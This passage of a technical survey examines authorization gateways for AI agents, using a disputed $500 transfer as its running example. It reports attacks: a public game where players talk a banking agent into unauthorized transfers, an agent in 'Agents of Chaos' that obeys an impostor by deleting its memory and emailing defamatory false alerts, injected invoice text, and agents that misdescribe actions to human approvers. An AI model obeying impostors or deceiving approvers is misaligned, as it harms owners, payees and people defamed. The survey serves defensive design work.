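- **MODIFY:** the transfer goes ahead with different parameters.
- **DEFER:** the transfer waits because information is missing or contradictory.
- **STEP_UP:** the transfer waits for a person's approval.

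A policy rule consists of a condition, a decision and a priority, with an optional function that modifies the action. In this format, the company's approval rule could look as follows (the values are made up for the payment):

```
policy: approve_every_transfer
  match:    action.tool == "payment"
            AND action.operation == "transfer"
  decision: STEP_UP
  priority: 100
  reason:   "Finance manager must approve"
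```

A rule with priority 1000 that denies transfers to accounts known for fraud would override this one. If two matching rules have the same priority and disagree, the system must defer. Conditions can also refer to what happened earlier in the session, for example whether the agent has read personal data.

DEFER and STEP_UP both pause the transfer, but a deferred transfer may not need a person. For example, if the supplier directory was offline, the gateway can look up the payee a minute later. If a deferral times out, the system must deny the action by default, and it must deny new actions when too many are waiting. Errico recommends but does not require denying an approval request that nobody answers.

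MODIFY invalidates any approval already signed for the action. If the gateway lowers the payment to $400 after the finance manager has approved $500, the hash changes and her approval no longer covers the transfer. Any modification therefore has to come before the approval. The planner also has to be notified of the change, or it may report that the full $500 was paid.

Asking a person to approve actions makes safety depend partly on that person's judgment. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* recorded no completed unsafe actions in 306 end-to-end trials, but 9% to 27% of unsafe authority, depending on the setup, still got through as unexecuted drafts. If a reviewer approves one of these drafts, the attack succeeds.

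### The Open Agent Passport test

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports a larger test with human attackers and presents the Open Agent Passport (OAP), a signed list of what an agent may do and within what limits. For each tool call, the software that runs the agent first calls a hook, a function that must return a decision before the tool can start.

The decision procedure first checks that the passport is active, that it includes the requested capability, that a policy for this capability exists, and that the agent's identity is verified to the required level. If any check fails, the procedure denies the action. It then applies the policy's rules, each of which describes a reason to deny. For example, if a passport has a limit of $100 per transaction, a rule denies a $500 charge. A sandbox that only restricts network connections would let the same charge through, because the agent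 is allowed to contact the payment service.

The default therefore changes from deny to allow partway through the procedure. An agent without the payment capability can't pay anyone, but an agent that has it can make any payment that no rule forbids. The sample rules for refunds cover the amount, the currency and the reason. If the company copied them for its payments, they would allow a $500 transfer to the attacker's account unless someone also added a rule about recipients. The print-shop payment faces a further gap, because the reference implementation doesn't yet support the procedure's option to ask a person.

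APort, the company that Uchibeke founded to develop OAP, runs a public game in which people try to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorized transfers. By March 2026 the game had produced 4,437 authorization decisions in 1,151 sessions. It has five tiers, and nobody had won the $5,000 prize for the hardest one. Uchibeke compares the two extremes:

| | Tier 1, permissive policy | Tier 5, restrictive policy |
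|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the policy engine | 586 | 1,911 |
| Denials | 5 | 1,911 |
| Successful attacks | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

Even with no successes in 879 attempts, the true success rate could be slightly above zero. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of no successes is (1 − p)^879. This falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/879), or about 0.0034, so the 95% upper bound is about 0.34%. Independence is a generous assumption, because the same people tried repeatedly and a single trick that worked could have spread and produced hundreds of successes.

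The bigger issue is that the tiers had different policies, though both used OAP with the same model. The tier 1 policy accepted any recipient and had high limits, so it stopped almost nothing, and tier 1 is a fair stand-in for an agent with hardly any gateway. It's less clear what tier 5 represents. Uchibeke describes its policy in one place as "zero capabilities, $0 limit" and in another as permitting transfers to listed recipients within certain limits. If the agent had no capabilities, even an honest customer couldn't have moved money, and disconnecting the agent from the bank would have given the same result.

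The denial counts suggest that the passport probably included the transfer capability, at least for part of the test. Without that capability, the engine denies a transfer with the reason "unknown capability", which it gave 1,453 times across all tiers. Even if all of those were in tier 5, and after setting aside another 150 tier 5 denials for malformed requests, at least 308 tier 5 denials had some other reason, such as a forbidden recipient. The engine would check the recipient only if the passport included the capability. But a limit of $0 would still have blocked every payment, and the comparison contains no legitimate payments that could show how many the restrictive policy lets through. The test is good evidence that the engine applies its rules whether or not the model has been deceived, but it provides little evidence about whether a policy can stop the attackers and still let the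 print shop get paid.

Uchibeke acknowledges that players chose their own tiers and mostly tried persuasion instead of attacking the protocol. A separate paper with the full method is still to come.

In 202 of the 788 tier 1 attempts, the engine made no decision, which Uchibeke attributes to the model declining to propose a transfer. Seven wins from before the engine was fully connected probably belong to this group, which would leave 195 refusals. The model's training and instructions therefore stopped at most about a quarter of the attempts.

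The problem also occurs outside games. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. An instruction to stay out of such a system is only more text in the planner's input. It may make an attempt less likely, but it doesn't close the connection or revoke a working credential. Unless another component blocks the request, the outcome depends on the model's behavior.

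### Why the executor alone must hold the credentials

OAP's protection depends on the agent's software calling the hook, and Uchibeke presents the claim that nobody can bypass the check as conditional on this. OAP also signs its decisions, but the signature is for the audit log. In the described procedure, the tool runs when the surrounding software allows it and does not require a signed decision.

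An executor that requires a permit is stronger only if the agent has no other way to reach the bank. Suppose the company's treasurer once logged in to the bank's website on the machine where the agent now runs, and the browser session is still open. The agent could make the transfer through that session. The gateway would never receive a proposal, and the bank would accept the session as a valid login. No signature scheme at the gateway can prevent this, so the company has to make sure the agent can't access anything that can authenticate to the bank.

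Rhodes and Kang build a lemma on this idea. It concerns trace completeness, the property that every effect within the declared boundary has an entry in the record. The lemma has four assumptions:

1. Only the executor's credentials can commit a lasting change within the boundary.
2. Before each commit, the executor must send an event to the recorder and receive a sealed acknowledgment.
3. No other credentials can commit such a change.
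4. The recorder's signing key is uncompromised.

Any lasting change m, such as the $500 transfer, went through the executor (assumptions 1 and 3). The executor had a sealed acknowledgment for some event e before it committed m (assumption 2), and nobody forged that acknowledgment (assumption 4). So the record contains an entry for m, with Seal(e) < Commit(m).

The proof is short because the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, and assumptions 1 and 3 are almost the same. The lemma is still useful because "record everything" is hard to verify, whereas an administrator can list every credential that can move the company's money and check who holds it. The forgotten browser session would be on that list, and the lemma doesn't apply as long as that session exists.

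The executor seals a record of each payment before it commits the payment, because in the opposite order a crash between the two steps would leave a transfer that nobody knows about. With the record sealed first, a crash leaves an entry without a transfer, and the company can ask the bank whether the money moved. The drawback is that the company can't pay anyone while the recorder is down.

The lemma is about records and doesn't guarantee that an action was permitted. An executor that recorded every transfer and then paid all of them, including the denied ones, would satisfy all four assumptions. Rhodes and Kang therefore need a separate rule that links each effect to a gateway decision allowing it, and their soundness theorem combines this rule with the lemma.

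*Faramesh* is inconsistent about the executor's role. Its interface description requires executors to reject any request without a valid permit, but its implementation notes describe the same check as an extra defense that correctness doesn't require. The notes suggest issuing credentials only after an action is permitted, and limiting them to that action. This could work just as well as the executor's check if the credential allows only one $500 transfer to the print shop. But many real credentials are broader. If one allowed any payment for the next five minutes, someone could still change the amount.

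The paper also describes a local mode in which the agent and the gateway may run in the same process, and says that this doesn't weaken the guarantees. I find that hard to believe if the agent can run its own code, because that code might read the gateway's signing key from memory. The paper does say that embedding the gateway in the agent assumes an intact host, but that is the assumption most in doubt when the planner is corrupted.

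### Effects that follow a denial

Rhodes and Kang require that after an action such as a payment is denied, no later event on the same branch of the execution has any effect or changes any stored data. Their counterexample is a system in which the gateway denies an action but the executor still writes a lasting cache entry.

A cache entry left by a denied action can help a later attack. Suppose the executor prepares transfers while it waits for the gateway, and saves the attacker's account in the bank's list of known payees. The gateway denies the transfer, but the payee stays on the list. If the company checks known payees less strictly, the next attempt may succeed.

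Rhodes and Kang's rule detects this only afterwards, and only if the record contains the write. To prevent it, the executor should change nothing until it has the permit.

Errico similarly requires that denied and deferred actions have no effects on the target systems. To test this, Errico proposes setting up a rule that denies an action, submitting the action, and verifying that it doesn't execute and that a receipt for the denial exists. This would catch a transfer that went through, but it could easily miss a leftover entry in the company's own software, which may not count as a target system.

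When OAP denies an action, it returns a reason, such as an exceeded limit, so that the agent can explain the problem to the user. A corrupted planner can use that reason to work out the limit. After a denial for $5,000, it could propose ten transfers of $500, each of which is a new action. Uchibeke acknowledges that version 1.0 of OAP has this weakness because it evaluates every call separately, and plans to add running totals in version 1.1. The sample passport already contains a daily cap of $25,000, though it is hard to see how rules without access to earlier transfers could enforce it.

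### Four places to put the check

Errico describes four placements for an AARM system. They differ in what the company has to control and in what escapes the check:

| Placement | What the company controls | What the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol gateway between agent and tools | The network | Direct web requests, raw database connections and terminal commands; also the user's original request, unless the application passes it on |
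| Library inside the agent | The agent's code | Calls from code that nobody connected to the library, including tools added later |
| Monitor in the operating system's kernel | The host machine | The meaning of an action, the content of encrypted traffic and the history of the session |
| Hook provided by the agent's vendor | Only the policy | Any tool that the vendor left outside the hook, and any context the vendor doesn't share |

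The library has access to the most information, since it can read the user's request, the conversation and the agent's memory. It is also the easiest to bypass, because it runs inside the program it is supposed to control. OAP's hooks are of this type. Uchibeke cites NVIDIA guidance that controls at this level are insufficient, because the application cannot monitor what happens after it hands control to another process.

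The kernel monitor has the opposite problem. Every network connection passes through it, and Errico rates it as the hardest to bypass. But when the executor pays the print shop, the monitor can observe only an encrypted connection to the bank and can't distinguish $500 from $5,000. Errico therefore rules out a kernel monitor as a complete AARM system and recommends it as a backstop. It could be a very good backstop for the payment, because it can allow only the executor's process to connect to the bank without interpreting the payment itself. A protocol gateway that checks the amount and a kernel rule that blocks other routes would together cover much of what each misses alone.

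When a vendor hosts the agent, the company using it controls neither the network nor the code. The company relies on the vendor to run a hook before each tool call takes effect, and can't easily verify that this happens every time. If the vendor offers no hook, Errico suggests placing the check at the tools the company provides. For payments, this may be the better choice even if the vendor offers a hook. If the company's payment service holds the bank credential and the agent can only send requests to that service, the company can refuse a transfer without the vendor's help.

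The ratings for these placements come from an analysis of the designs. Errico reports no measurements of how often attackers get past each one.

### Do the bypass tests agree with the coverage figures?

*Faramesh* does have measurements. It reports five kinds of bypass attempt against an executor that requires a signed permit:

| Attempt | Successes |
|---|---|
| Calling the tool directly | 0 of 10,000 |
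| Calling it through a different client library | 0 of 10,000 |
| Using an old permit for a new action | 0 of 10,000 |
| Using a permit from an outdated policy | 0 of 50,000 |
| Sending identical requests at the same time | 0 double executions in 1,000,000 |

All of these attempts end at an executor that checks permits, so they show that the check works. None of them tests a route that bypasses the executor, such as the treasurer's browser session.

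If no bypass attempt succeeded, the coverage figure should be exactly 1, because only executions without a valid permit lower it. The paper reports 0.9987 with bypass attempts and 0.9993 without them. Read literally, the second figure means that 7 in 10,000 execution attempts went through without a valid permit even when nobody was trying to bypass the gateway.

The mismatch is unlikely to be due to chance. If 13 in 10,000 direct calls succeeded on average, the probability of seeing no successes in 10,000 calls would be about e^−13, or two in a million.

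The paper attributes the lower figure to probes without permits and, in normal operation, to injected faults and deliberately malformed requests. This doesn't fit the definition, because a probe that the executor rejects is not an execution and shouldn't lower the figure. If malformed requests did execute, the system failed open, which contradicts the report that it denies requests by default.

The paper later gives a second definition of coverage, as the share of actions with external effects that the gateway evaluated beforehand. This doesn't resolve the conflict. A rejected probe has no external effect, so it isn't counted, and coverage is again 1.

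The figures probably count rejected attempts. If so, they are compatible with the table of zeros, but 0.9987 reflects only how many bad requests the testers mixed in and does not measure how well the system blocks them. The number of attempts, rejections and executions in each run would settle the question.

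## How can a forged identity, approval or delegation be detected?

An attacker who wants the company's money can send a chat message posing as the clerk, or insert a line of text saying that the finance manager approved the transfer. If several agents pass the task along, the attacker can also invent a link in the record of who delegated to whom. A forger can write the same words as the real person, so the gateway needs evidence that the forger can't produce. In the published designs, this is nearly always a tag or signature made with a secret key.

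### Impostors in a live test

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed how agents behave without such evidence. In February 2026 they gave agents email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, persistent memory and permission to run programs. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to break the agents.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to "Chris", the name of the owner of an agent called Ash. In the channel where the researcher had already aroused suspicion, Ash checked the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation there and accepted the impostor based on the name and tone. On the impostor's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings,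 changed its own name and reassigned administrative access. Another researcher later used the same trick to make Ash email its whole mailing list a false emergency warning containing defamatory claims about a named person.

Two other agents, Doug and Mira, received an email from a researcher who claimed to be their owner, Andy, and said that an impostor had taken over Andy's accounts. Both agents correctly rejected this false claim. But they checked it by messaging Andy's Discord account to ask whether he still controlled it, and an impostor using the account would also have said yes.

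Shapira and colleagues showed that these failures can happen but did not try to estimate how often they do. Several researchers had failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded through a new channel. The setup also did not follow the security advice for OpenClaw, the software behind the agents, which warns against giving untrusted people direct access to channels like Discord. Both successful impersonations described above involved the same agent, Ash. Storing the owner's permanent user ID in Ash's instructions might have stopped them, but it wouldn't help against someone who had stolen the owner's account.

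### A tag on every message

*aiAuthZ* takes the question of who is speaking away from the model. Each user has a secret key, and the user's software attaches a message authentication code to every message:

```
tag = HMAC(clerk's key; user ID, session ID,
           hash of the message, nonce, time)
```

HMAC is a standard way to build such a code from a hash function. The gateway runs on a host for which the agent holds no credentials. It checks that the time falls within a window (300 seconds by default), recomputes the tag with its own copy of the clerk's key, and checks that the nonce is new. Someone who only copies the clerk's display name fails the tag check in every channel, old or new.

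The first verified message ties the session to one user. Every tool call must then cite the latest verified message, and the gateway applies the rules for that user's role.

However, the call doesn't have to match the message it cites. Suppose the clerk signs "pay invoice 1042" and the hidden line in the invoice corrupts the planner. The transfer to the attacker then cites a genuine message from the clerk. The paper acknowledges that identity does not restrain an injection that acts with the current user's authority, so only the rules on arguments and call rates are left to stop it.

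The receipts have a similar gap because their tags cover the user, the message identifier and the hash of the message, but not the tool call. The paper nonetheless describes a receipt, issued as a QR code, as proof that a particular person authorized a particular action. In 25 trials with the wrong key, no forged receipt passed. A genuine receipt is good evidence that the clerk sent the message, but weaker evidence that the clerk wanted this transfer.

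### How much of the result comes from identity?

The author's own evaluation mostly tests the gateway's rules. In the largest experiment, 15 language models faced eight attack scenarios adapted from *Agents of Chaos*. Each model ran each scenario five times, and the result counted as an attempt if any run included a dangerous tool call. Among the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half of the scenarios. The models made an attempt in 44 of the 116 model-scenario combinations.

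The gateway blocked every attempt. But the experiment fixed the caller's role as "non-owner" in advance, and the policy denied the dangerous tools to non-owners. The paper concedes that the block follows directly from this setup. The experiment does establish that the differences between models don't affect the result at the gateway.

The identity check had no effect in a test on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests tool-using agents against prompt injection. The test used the benchmark's banking tasks, with two models and 20 pairs of a user task and an injected instruction per condition. Neither model completed an attack even without a defense, so the gateway could not lower the attack success rate. The gateway did block seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and password changes, but it did so with a list of known payees. The identity check could not catch these calls because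 the injected text acted under the real user's identity. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, and when there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models.

A comparison on nine cases reconstructed from *Agents of Chaos* isolates identity better:

| Design | Cases blocked |
|---|---|
| Full *aiAuthZ* design | 9 of 9 |
| Rules on arguments without user identity, modeled on the Open Agent Passport | 4 of 9 |
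| Delegation tokens without rules on arguments, modeled on the Agent Identity Protocol | 0 of 9 |

The zero means little, since a delegation protocol is supposed to work alongside a separate policy. The five cases that the rules on arguments missed are more informative, because in each one an impostor used a tool that the owner legitimately needs, such as the command line or an ordinary file operation. A rule based only on the action has to either allow the tool for both of them or block it for both.

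This reasoning is more convincing than the score. The author tested simplified rebuilds of both rival designs instead of running the original code. In a separate test of the same nine cases on six models, no model made a dangerous call in three of the cases, so the comparison probably includes calls written specifically for it.

### What the manager's signature has to cover

Verifying an identity does not prove approval of a particular transfer. *Compaction Laundering* (Dabirsiaghi, 2026) reports that coding agents have accepted approvals forged as text in their context as real.

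A genuine one-time code from the finance manager may not be enough either, because it shows that she was involved but not what she agreed to. If she reads the code to the agent, the agent could use it to send $5,000 to a stranger. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) points to the European rules for remote payments, which address this problem. The payer must see the amount and the payee, the code must be linked to both, and a change to either must invalidate the code.

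Kodathala also wrote *aiAuthZ*, which has no step where a person approves one specific action. The new design, Agent Step-Up (ASU), adds it. For the payment it works as follows:

1. The gateway converts the proposed transfer into its canonical form a and computes h = H(a).
2. It generates an approval card from a and shows it on the manager's phone. The card doesn't pass through the agent.
3. If she approves, the phone signs a challenge that commits to h, an approval number and a nonce.
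4. The gateway verifies the signature and executes the stored a. If the agent sends different arguments in the meantime, the gateway refuses them.

In many existing systems, the manager could approve one action and the agent could carry out another. The simplest cause is that the agent writes the description she reads. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to send a report to their boss, and the corrupted agent adds a hidden copy to an outside address. The researchers showed this request to 15 language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved it when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown a card generated from the actual call.

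An approval card can also omit details the user needs. The sample card in Google's Agent Payments Protocol shows a name chosen by the merchant, but the signed payment is tied to the merchant's identifier, so two different payees can look the same on screen. The protocol's checks still rejected every attempt to redirect a payment. Approval forms in the Model Context Protocol are weaker because the user's answer isn't tied to any action. In one test, a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical requests, and both went through after the user accepted.

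An accurate approval card doesn't protect the user if the arguments can change after approval. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten software packages for running agents and could test eight of them for whether the approved arguments stayed fixed. In four, someone or something outside the approval, such as whoever resumed the paused task, could change what the agent executed. Three passed and one passed in part.

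Finally, an approved call may run unchanged and still do more than its text suggests. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) gives an example with no attacker. A developer approves a command that saves work to a code repository, where a script automatically adds other changed files to every save. The agent later runs exactly the approved command and saves an edit that the developer didn't mean to include. This happened in 9 of 20 runs. Wang planted the script and tested only one product, Claude Code, so the rate is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use. But a token that tied the approval to the command, the session and several other fields made no significant difference, because every field matched.

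The manager's signature on the $500 transfer likewise doesn't cover side effects, such as a new entry in the list of known payees, unless the card mentions them.

### How HDP links one delegation to the next

When several agents are involved, the one that requests the transfer may never have interacted with the manager. Suppose she authorizes a coordinating agent, which passes the invoice to an invoice agent, which passes the transfer to a payment agent. Dalugoda's protocol, HDP, records these steps in one token.

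The root signature, made when the manager gives her authorization, covers three things. The header contains the token's number, session and expiry time. The principal field identifies the manager. The scope states in plain language what she authorized, and can also list permitted tools and a maximum number of hops. Each agent then adds a hop with a sequence number, its own identifier, the time and a summary of what it is doing. The signature on a hop covers the root signature and all earlier hops:

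```
s0 = Sign(header, principal, scope, empty chain)
s1 = Sign(s0, hop 1)
s2 = Sign(s0, hop 1, s1, hop 2)
s3 = Sign(s0, hop 1, s1, hop 2, s2, hop 3)
```

To check the token, a verifier needs only the issuer's public key, the current session identifier and the time. It reconstructs what each signature should cover and rejects the token at the first mismatch. An attacker without the signing key would get these results:

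| Change to the token | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace "$500" with "$5,000" in the scope | The root signature fails |
| Reword the summary in hop 2 | The signatures on hops 2 and 3 fail |
| Insert an invented hop after hop 1 | The new hop has no valid signature, and the later signatures fail |
| Delete hop 2 | The sequence has a gap, and the signature on hop 3 fails |
| Delete hop 3, the last one | All checks pass |

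The last row is an exception to the paper's claim that removing a hop makes verification fail. Nothing after the final hop refers to it, so the shortened token is the valid token from one step earlier. The payment agent could use this to hide its part in the task. HDP's verification steps don't include checking that the last agent in the chain is the one making the request, so the bank tool would have to check this separately.

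A larger weakness in version 0.1 is that the issuer's key signs every hop. Dalugoda acknowledges that a hop signature therefore shows that the issuer recorded the hop, not that the named agent produced it. If the issuer signs whatever an agent submits, a corrupted agent could name a different agent in its hop. If each agent has a copy of the key instead, any agent can rewrite the whole token, including the manager's authorization. The plan for version 0.2 is to give each agent its own key.

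*AgentCap* (2026) has the delegating agent sign each hop and limits the authority it can pass on. An agent authorized to pay the print shop $500 can delegate that much authority or less, and the system treats a request for more as malformed. The verifier also checks every hop for revocation.

Even if each agent has its own key, a thief can forge a delegation when only the receiving agent has to sign it. For example, a thief who steals the payment agent's key could sign a false record that the coordinating agent delegated a new transfer to the payment agent. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) compares three kinds of record and finds that such a forgery is rejected only when the record requires signatures from both agents. The thief would then also need the coordinating agent's key or cooperation.

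### Does a valid chain show that the action matches the request?

Verifying a token doesn't show that the person authorized the final action, because a token for paying a print shop still verifies when the final call pays someone else. Surapani and colleagues call this the transitive delegation problem, in which an action is authenticated but is no longer connected to what the person authorized.

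The summaries in the hops don't restore the connection, because they come from the agents and can be misleading. The Agent Identity Protocol has a comparable weakness. According to *AIP* (2026), the agent that did the work signs the report on it by default, and version 1 does not require a signature from anyone else.

Someone therefore has to compare the action with the request. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) gives this job to an auditor, who verifies the signatures, then checks the content for wrong answers, wrong delegations and attempts to extract confidential information. The auditor works from the complete series of messages, which helps it find the corrupted agent, but its check may come too late to stop a bank transfer.

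*SentinelAgent* (2026) instead includes the user's intent in every delegation token, both as text and as a vector (a list of numbers representing its meaning), so the system can compare later steps with the original request. However, vectors seem better at detecting a change of topic than a change of payee, since two sentences that differ only in an account number are likely to have similar vectors.

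Exact limits are more promising for payments. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* derives such limits from the user's words and records them in a certificate. If the software misreads the request, the certificate is still guaranteed never to permit more than the static policy allows, but the agent is no longer guaranteed to stay within the request. The paper identifies the precision of the certificates as the main remaining bottleneck.

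Better interpretation of the clerk's request can't fully protect the print-shop payment, because the request contains the amount and the invoice number but no account number. If the planner takes the account number from the invoice, the attacker supplies it. Even a perfect certificate of the clerk's words wouldn't specify the account, so the company has to check the account number against its own supplier records.

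### Stolen keys and deceived people

A signature made with a stolen key passes every check that a genuine one passes. The thief can also backdate it, because the signer writes the time in the token. HDP's procedure for replacing keys is designed for routine changes, so verifiers keep accepting the old key until the tokens signed with it have expired. After a theft, they would have to reject the old key immediately, along with any genuine tokens that depend on it. This is harder in a protocol designed to work offline, because a verifier without a connection may not learn of the theft in time.

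In *aiAuthZ*, the gateway shares the clerk's key, so the gateway's operator could forge a message from the clerk without stealing anything. ASU avoids this by keeping the manager's private key on her phone, but it still depends on someone having registered the right phone. An attacker who can register a key before she does can approve payments in her name, so ASU requires a one-time registration token that reaches her by a separate route.

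The phone also signs the challenge without displaying it, so the manager relies on the web page that shows her the card. A malicious page could show the $500 payment and have the phone sign a different one. ASU therefore has to trust the gateway that serves the page.

An agent can deceive a person into approving a fraudulent payment even when all the keys are safe. Kodathala and colleagues modeled a person who decides from the agent's explanation and ignores the rest of the approval card. In their model, the agent describes a payment of 5 to Alice, the actual payment is 500 to an attacker, and the person approves. The signature is valid and covers the real payment, so it would later count as evidence that the person authorized it.

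They also measured how much an honest card helps, using 609 attack combinations from AgentDojo in which the agent lied about its action:

| Simulated approver | Attack success with the agent's description only | With ASU's card |
|---|---|---|
| Compares what is shown with the task | 54% | 3% |
| Believes the agent's text whenever it is visible | 54% | 54% |

The card made no difference to the trusting approver because it still contained the agent's explanation, in a box marked as untrusted. Without the box, the success rate fell to 5%. Leaving the explanation out therefore seems safer for a payment, where the approver can usually decide from the amount and the payee.

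With the card, language models acting as approvers also refused more attacks, with the share rising from 30% to 98% across 15 models. But they refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test material contained placeholder text that looked suspicious.

The study had no human participants, so these figures don't measure how often real people would be fooled. The same caution applies to flooding the approver with requests, which succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated person with assumed error rates, even when the number of requests was limited.

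An accurate card may not protect the finance manager from the altered invoice either. It would show the attacker's account number and could flag it as a first-time recipient, but she probably doesn't know the print shop's account number by heart, and it's not unusual for suppliers to change banks. She could check by calling the print shop on a phone number she already has. If she approves without calling, her signature on the transfer to the attacker is valid.

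## How can one approval be used more than once, and what prevents it?

Suppose the finance manager has checked the account number, and her approval of the $500 transfer is genuine. The print shop could still receive $1,000 if the company's software acts on her approval twice. An attacker can try to cause this, but a badly timed network failure can also cause it.

### Copied messages

In a classical replay attack, the attacker copies a valid message, such as the signed order to pay the print shop, and sends it again.

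The usual remedies are an expiry time, a nonce and a single-use token. The receiver rejects expired messages, so it only has to store each nonce until the message expires. A single-use token applies the idea of a nonce to a permission. The receiver marks the permission's identifier as used when someone first presents it.

*RFC 9449* describes how a client can prove, with each request, that it holds the key belonging to its access token. But malicious code running inside the client can prepare proofs with future dates and send them to an attacker for later use. The server can prevent this by choosing a nonce that the attacker couldn't predict and requiring each proof to include it.

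The receiver also needs one shared list of used identifiers. Attesto, a software library for this standard, keeps a separate list on each server by default. Its documentation warns that when several servers share the traffic, a captured proof works once on each. A company with four gateway servers could pay a copied order four times. The documentation recommends a shared database that checks and records an identifier in a single operation.

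### A fresh token for an old approval

Even a perfect list of used tokens doesn't help in a case described by Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*. Applied to the print shop, it goes like this:

1. The manager approves the $500 transfer, and the gateway issues a single-use token z1.
2. The executor uses z1, and the bank moves the money.
3. The bank's acknowledgement gets lost on the way back.
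4. The agent has no answer, so it requests the transfer again.
5. The gateway finds a valid approval for this transfer and issues a new token, z2.
6. The executor uses z2, and the bank moves another $500.

Nobody used a token twice, so the list of used tokens has nothing to object to.

A deterministic gateway like the one in *Faramesh* can easily accept the same approval twice. If the manager's approval remains in the state and nothing records that it has been used, the gateway permits the second request for the same reason it permitted the first.

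The gateway could instead mark her approval as used when it issues z1. But if the first request never reached the bank, the print shop isn't paid and the agent has to ask her for approval again. If the first request was only delayed and she approves again, the company pays twice. The gateway therefore has to record both whether anyone has used the approval and how far the payment got.

### One authorization, three counts

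Xu and colleagues call this problem semantic replay, which means using an authorization beyond its limit even if every token is used only once. To define the limit, they separate the authorization from the tokens that represent it:

```
σ = (P_u, h_c, h_a, R)
α = (σ, e_u, b)
```

The payment's action identity σ consists of the user P_u (the manager), a hash h_c of the operation ("transfer"), a hash h_a of its complete arguments (the amount, payee and invoice number), and the resource R (the company's account). The confirmation event e_u is the manager's particular act of approving, and the budget b is the number of times the company may carry out the action. The authorization α combines σ, e_u and b, with b = 1 for this payment.

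The session, the task and the executor's identity aren't part of α. They restrict who may use the approval and where, but a restart in a new session doesn't entitle anyone to a second payment.

The definition then limits three counts over the whole execution:

```
N_issue(α)  ≤ b
N_admit(α)  ≤ b
N_effect(α) ≤ b
```

N_issue counts the uses that the system makes available, N_admit counts those it lets an executor start, and N_effect counts the transfers that actually happen. The counts can go wrong in several ways:

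| Failure | On the $500 payment |
|---|---|
| Replay of an old token | Someone presents z1 again |
| Fresh reissue | The gateway issues z2 for the same approval |
| Concurrent issuance | Two gateway processes each create a record for the approval |
| Concurrent admission | Two executors both find the approval unused, and both pay |
| Use by another principal | A different agent presents a copied authorization |
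| Replay of the confirmation | One act of approval leads to two authorizations |
| Duplication after a crash | A restarted executor doesn't know about the transfer and repeats it |

A list of used tokens prevents only the first of these. Many of the others can happen without an attacker, but an attacker can make them more likely, for example by planting an instruction for the agent to retry.

### Issued, prepared, committed

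CapLease, a system proposed by Xu and colleagues, records each authorization in a ledger, a database that survives crashes. CapLease starts after another component has decided to allow the action. Each permitted use, called a slot, goes through three states.

At issuance, the ledger accepts only one record for each pair (σ, e_u). If an acknowledgement is lost and the agent asks again, the database returns the existing record, so the agent gets no new budget. The system also checks that the confirmation belongs to this action, user and budget.

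**Prepared.** Before calling the bank, the executor has to change the slot from "issued" to "prepared". If two executors could first read the state and then write it in separate steps, both might read "issued" and both might pay. The database therefore performs a compare-and-swap, which checks the old value and writes the new one as an indivisible step. One executor succeeds, and the other finds the slot taken. The successful executor also receives a key,

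```
k = H(ν ‖ j ‖ tool)
```

where ν is the number of the ledger record, j is the number of the slot, and ‖ joins the values together. The key stays the same however often the executor has to retry.

The executor sends the transfer and k to the bank. The ledger marks the slot as committed only if the bank's receipt contains the same k.

The manager can revoke her approval while the slot is in the issued state. If she revokes it at the same moment as an executor prepares the transfer, the ledger orders the two operations and only the first takes effect. She can't revoke it once the slot is prepared, because the money may already have moved.

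If the agent delegates the task, the second agent gets its share from the first agent's budget. The second agent's permission can be narrower than the first's, but it cannot authorize an additional payment.

A crash can interrupt the payment at several points:

| Time of the crash | State in the ledger | Has the bank paid? | What the executor does after restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preparation | Issued | No | Prepares the transfer as usual |
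| After preparation, before the call | Prepared | No | Sends the transfer with k |
| After the transfer, before the receipt is recorded | Prepared | Yes | Sends the transfer with k again |
| After the commit | Committed | Yes | Nothing |

The executor can't distinguish the two middle rows, so it does the same thing in both. This is safe only if the bank recognizes k and returns the earlier result instead of paying again. A service with this property is idempotent, which means repeating a request has no further effect.

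### Why the bank has to cooperate

The first two limits, the uniqueness rule on issuance and the compare-and-swap on admission, depend only on the company's ledger. The third also depends on the bank, because the ledger and the bank can't commit a change in a single transaction. When Xu and colleagues replaced the receiving service with one that ignored the key, crashes between the effect and the receipt led to duplicate effects.

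*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) proves that checking the account before retrying is not always enough to prevent a double payment. Suppose the bank doesn't answer. The request may be lost, or it may be stuck in a queue and arrive later. Until it arrives, the account looks the same in both cases. An agent that reliably gets the print shop paid when the request is lost must at some point send the transfer again, and if the delay is long enough, it will also do so when the request is only delayed. The delayed request then arrives too, and the print shop receives $1,000.

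If the bank promises that no request takes longer than two minutes, the agent can wait that long, plus any delay in the account listing, and then check. Without such a promise, waiting is slow and unreliable. In Li's simulation with delays between 40 seconds and two hours, software that waited up to an hour before checking produced exactly one effect in 84% of runs and took about 50 simulated minutes per run on average. Using keys on every request, attached automatically where the model left them out, raised the success rate to 94% and cut the average time to 1.5 minutes.

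Keys are enough to make a request take effect exactly once. If every copy of a request has the same key and the service executes at most one request per key, the request can't take effect twice. If the executor also keeps sending the request until it gets an acknowledgement, the request takes effect at least once.

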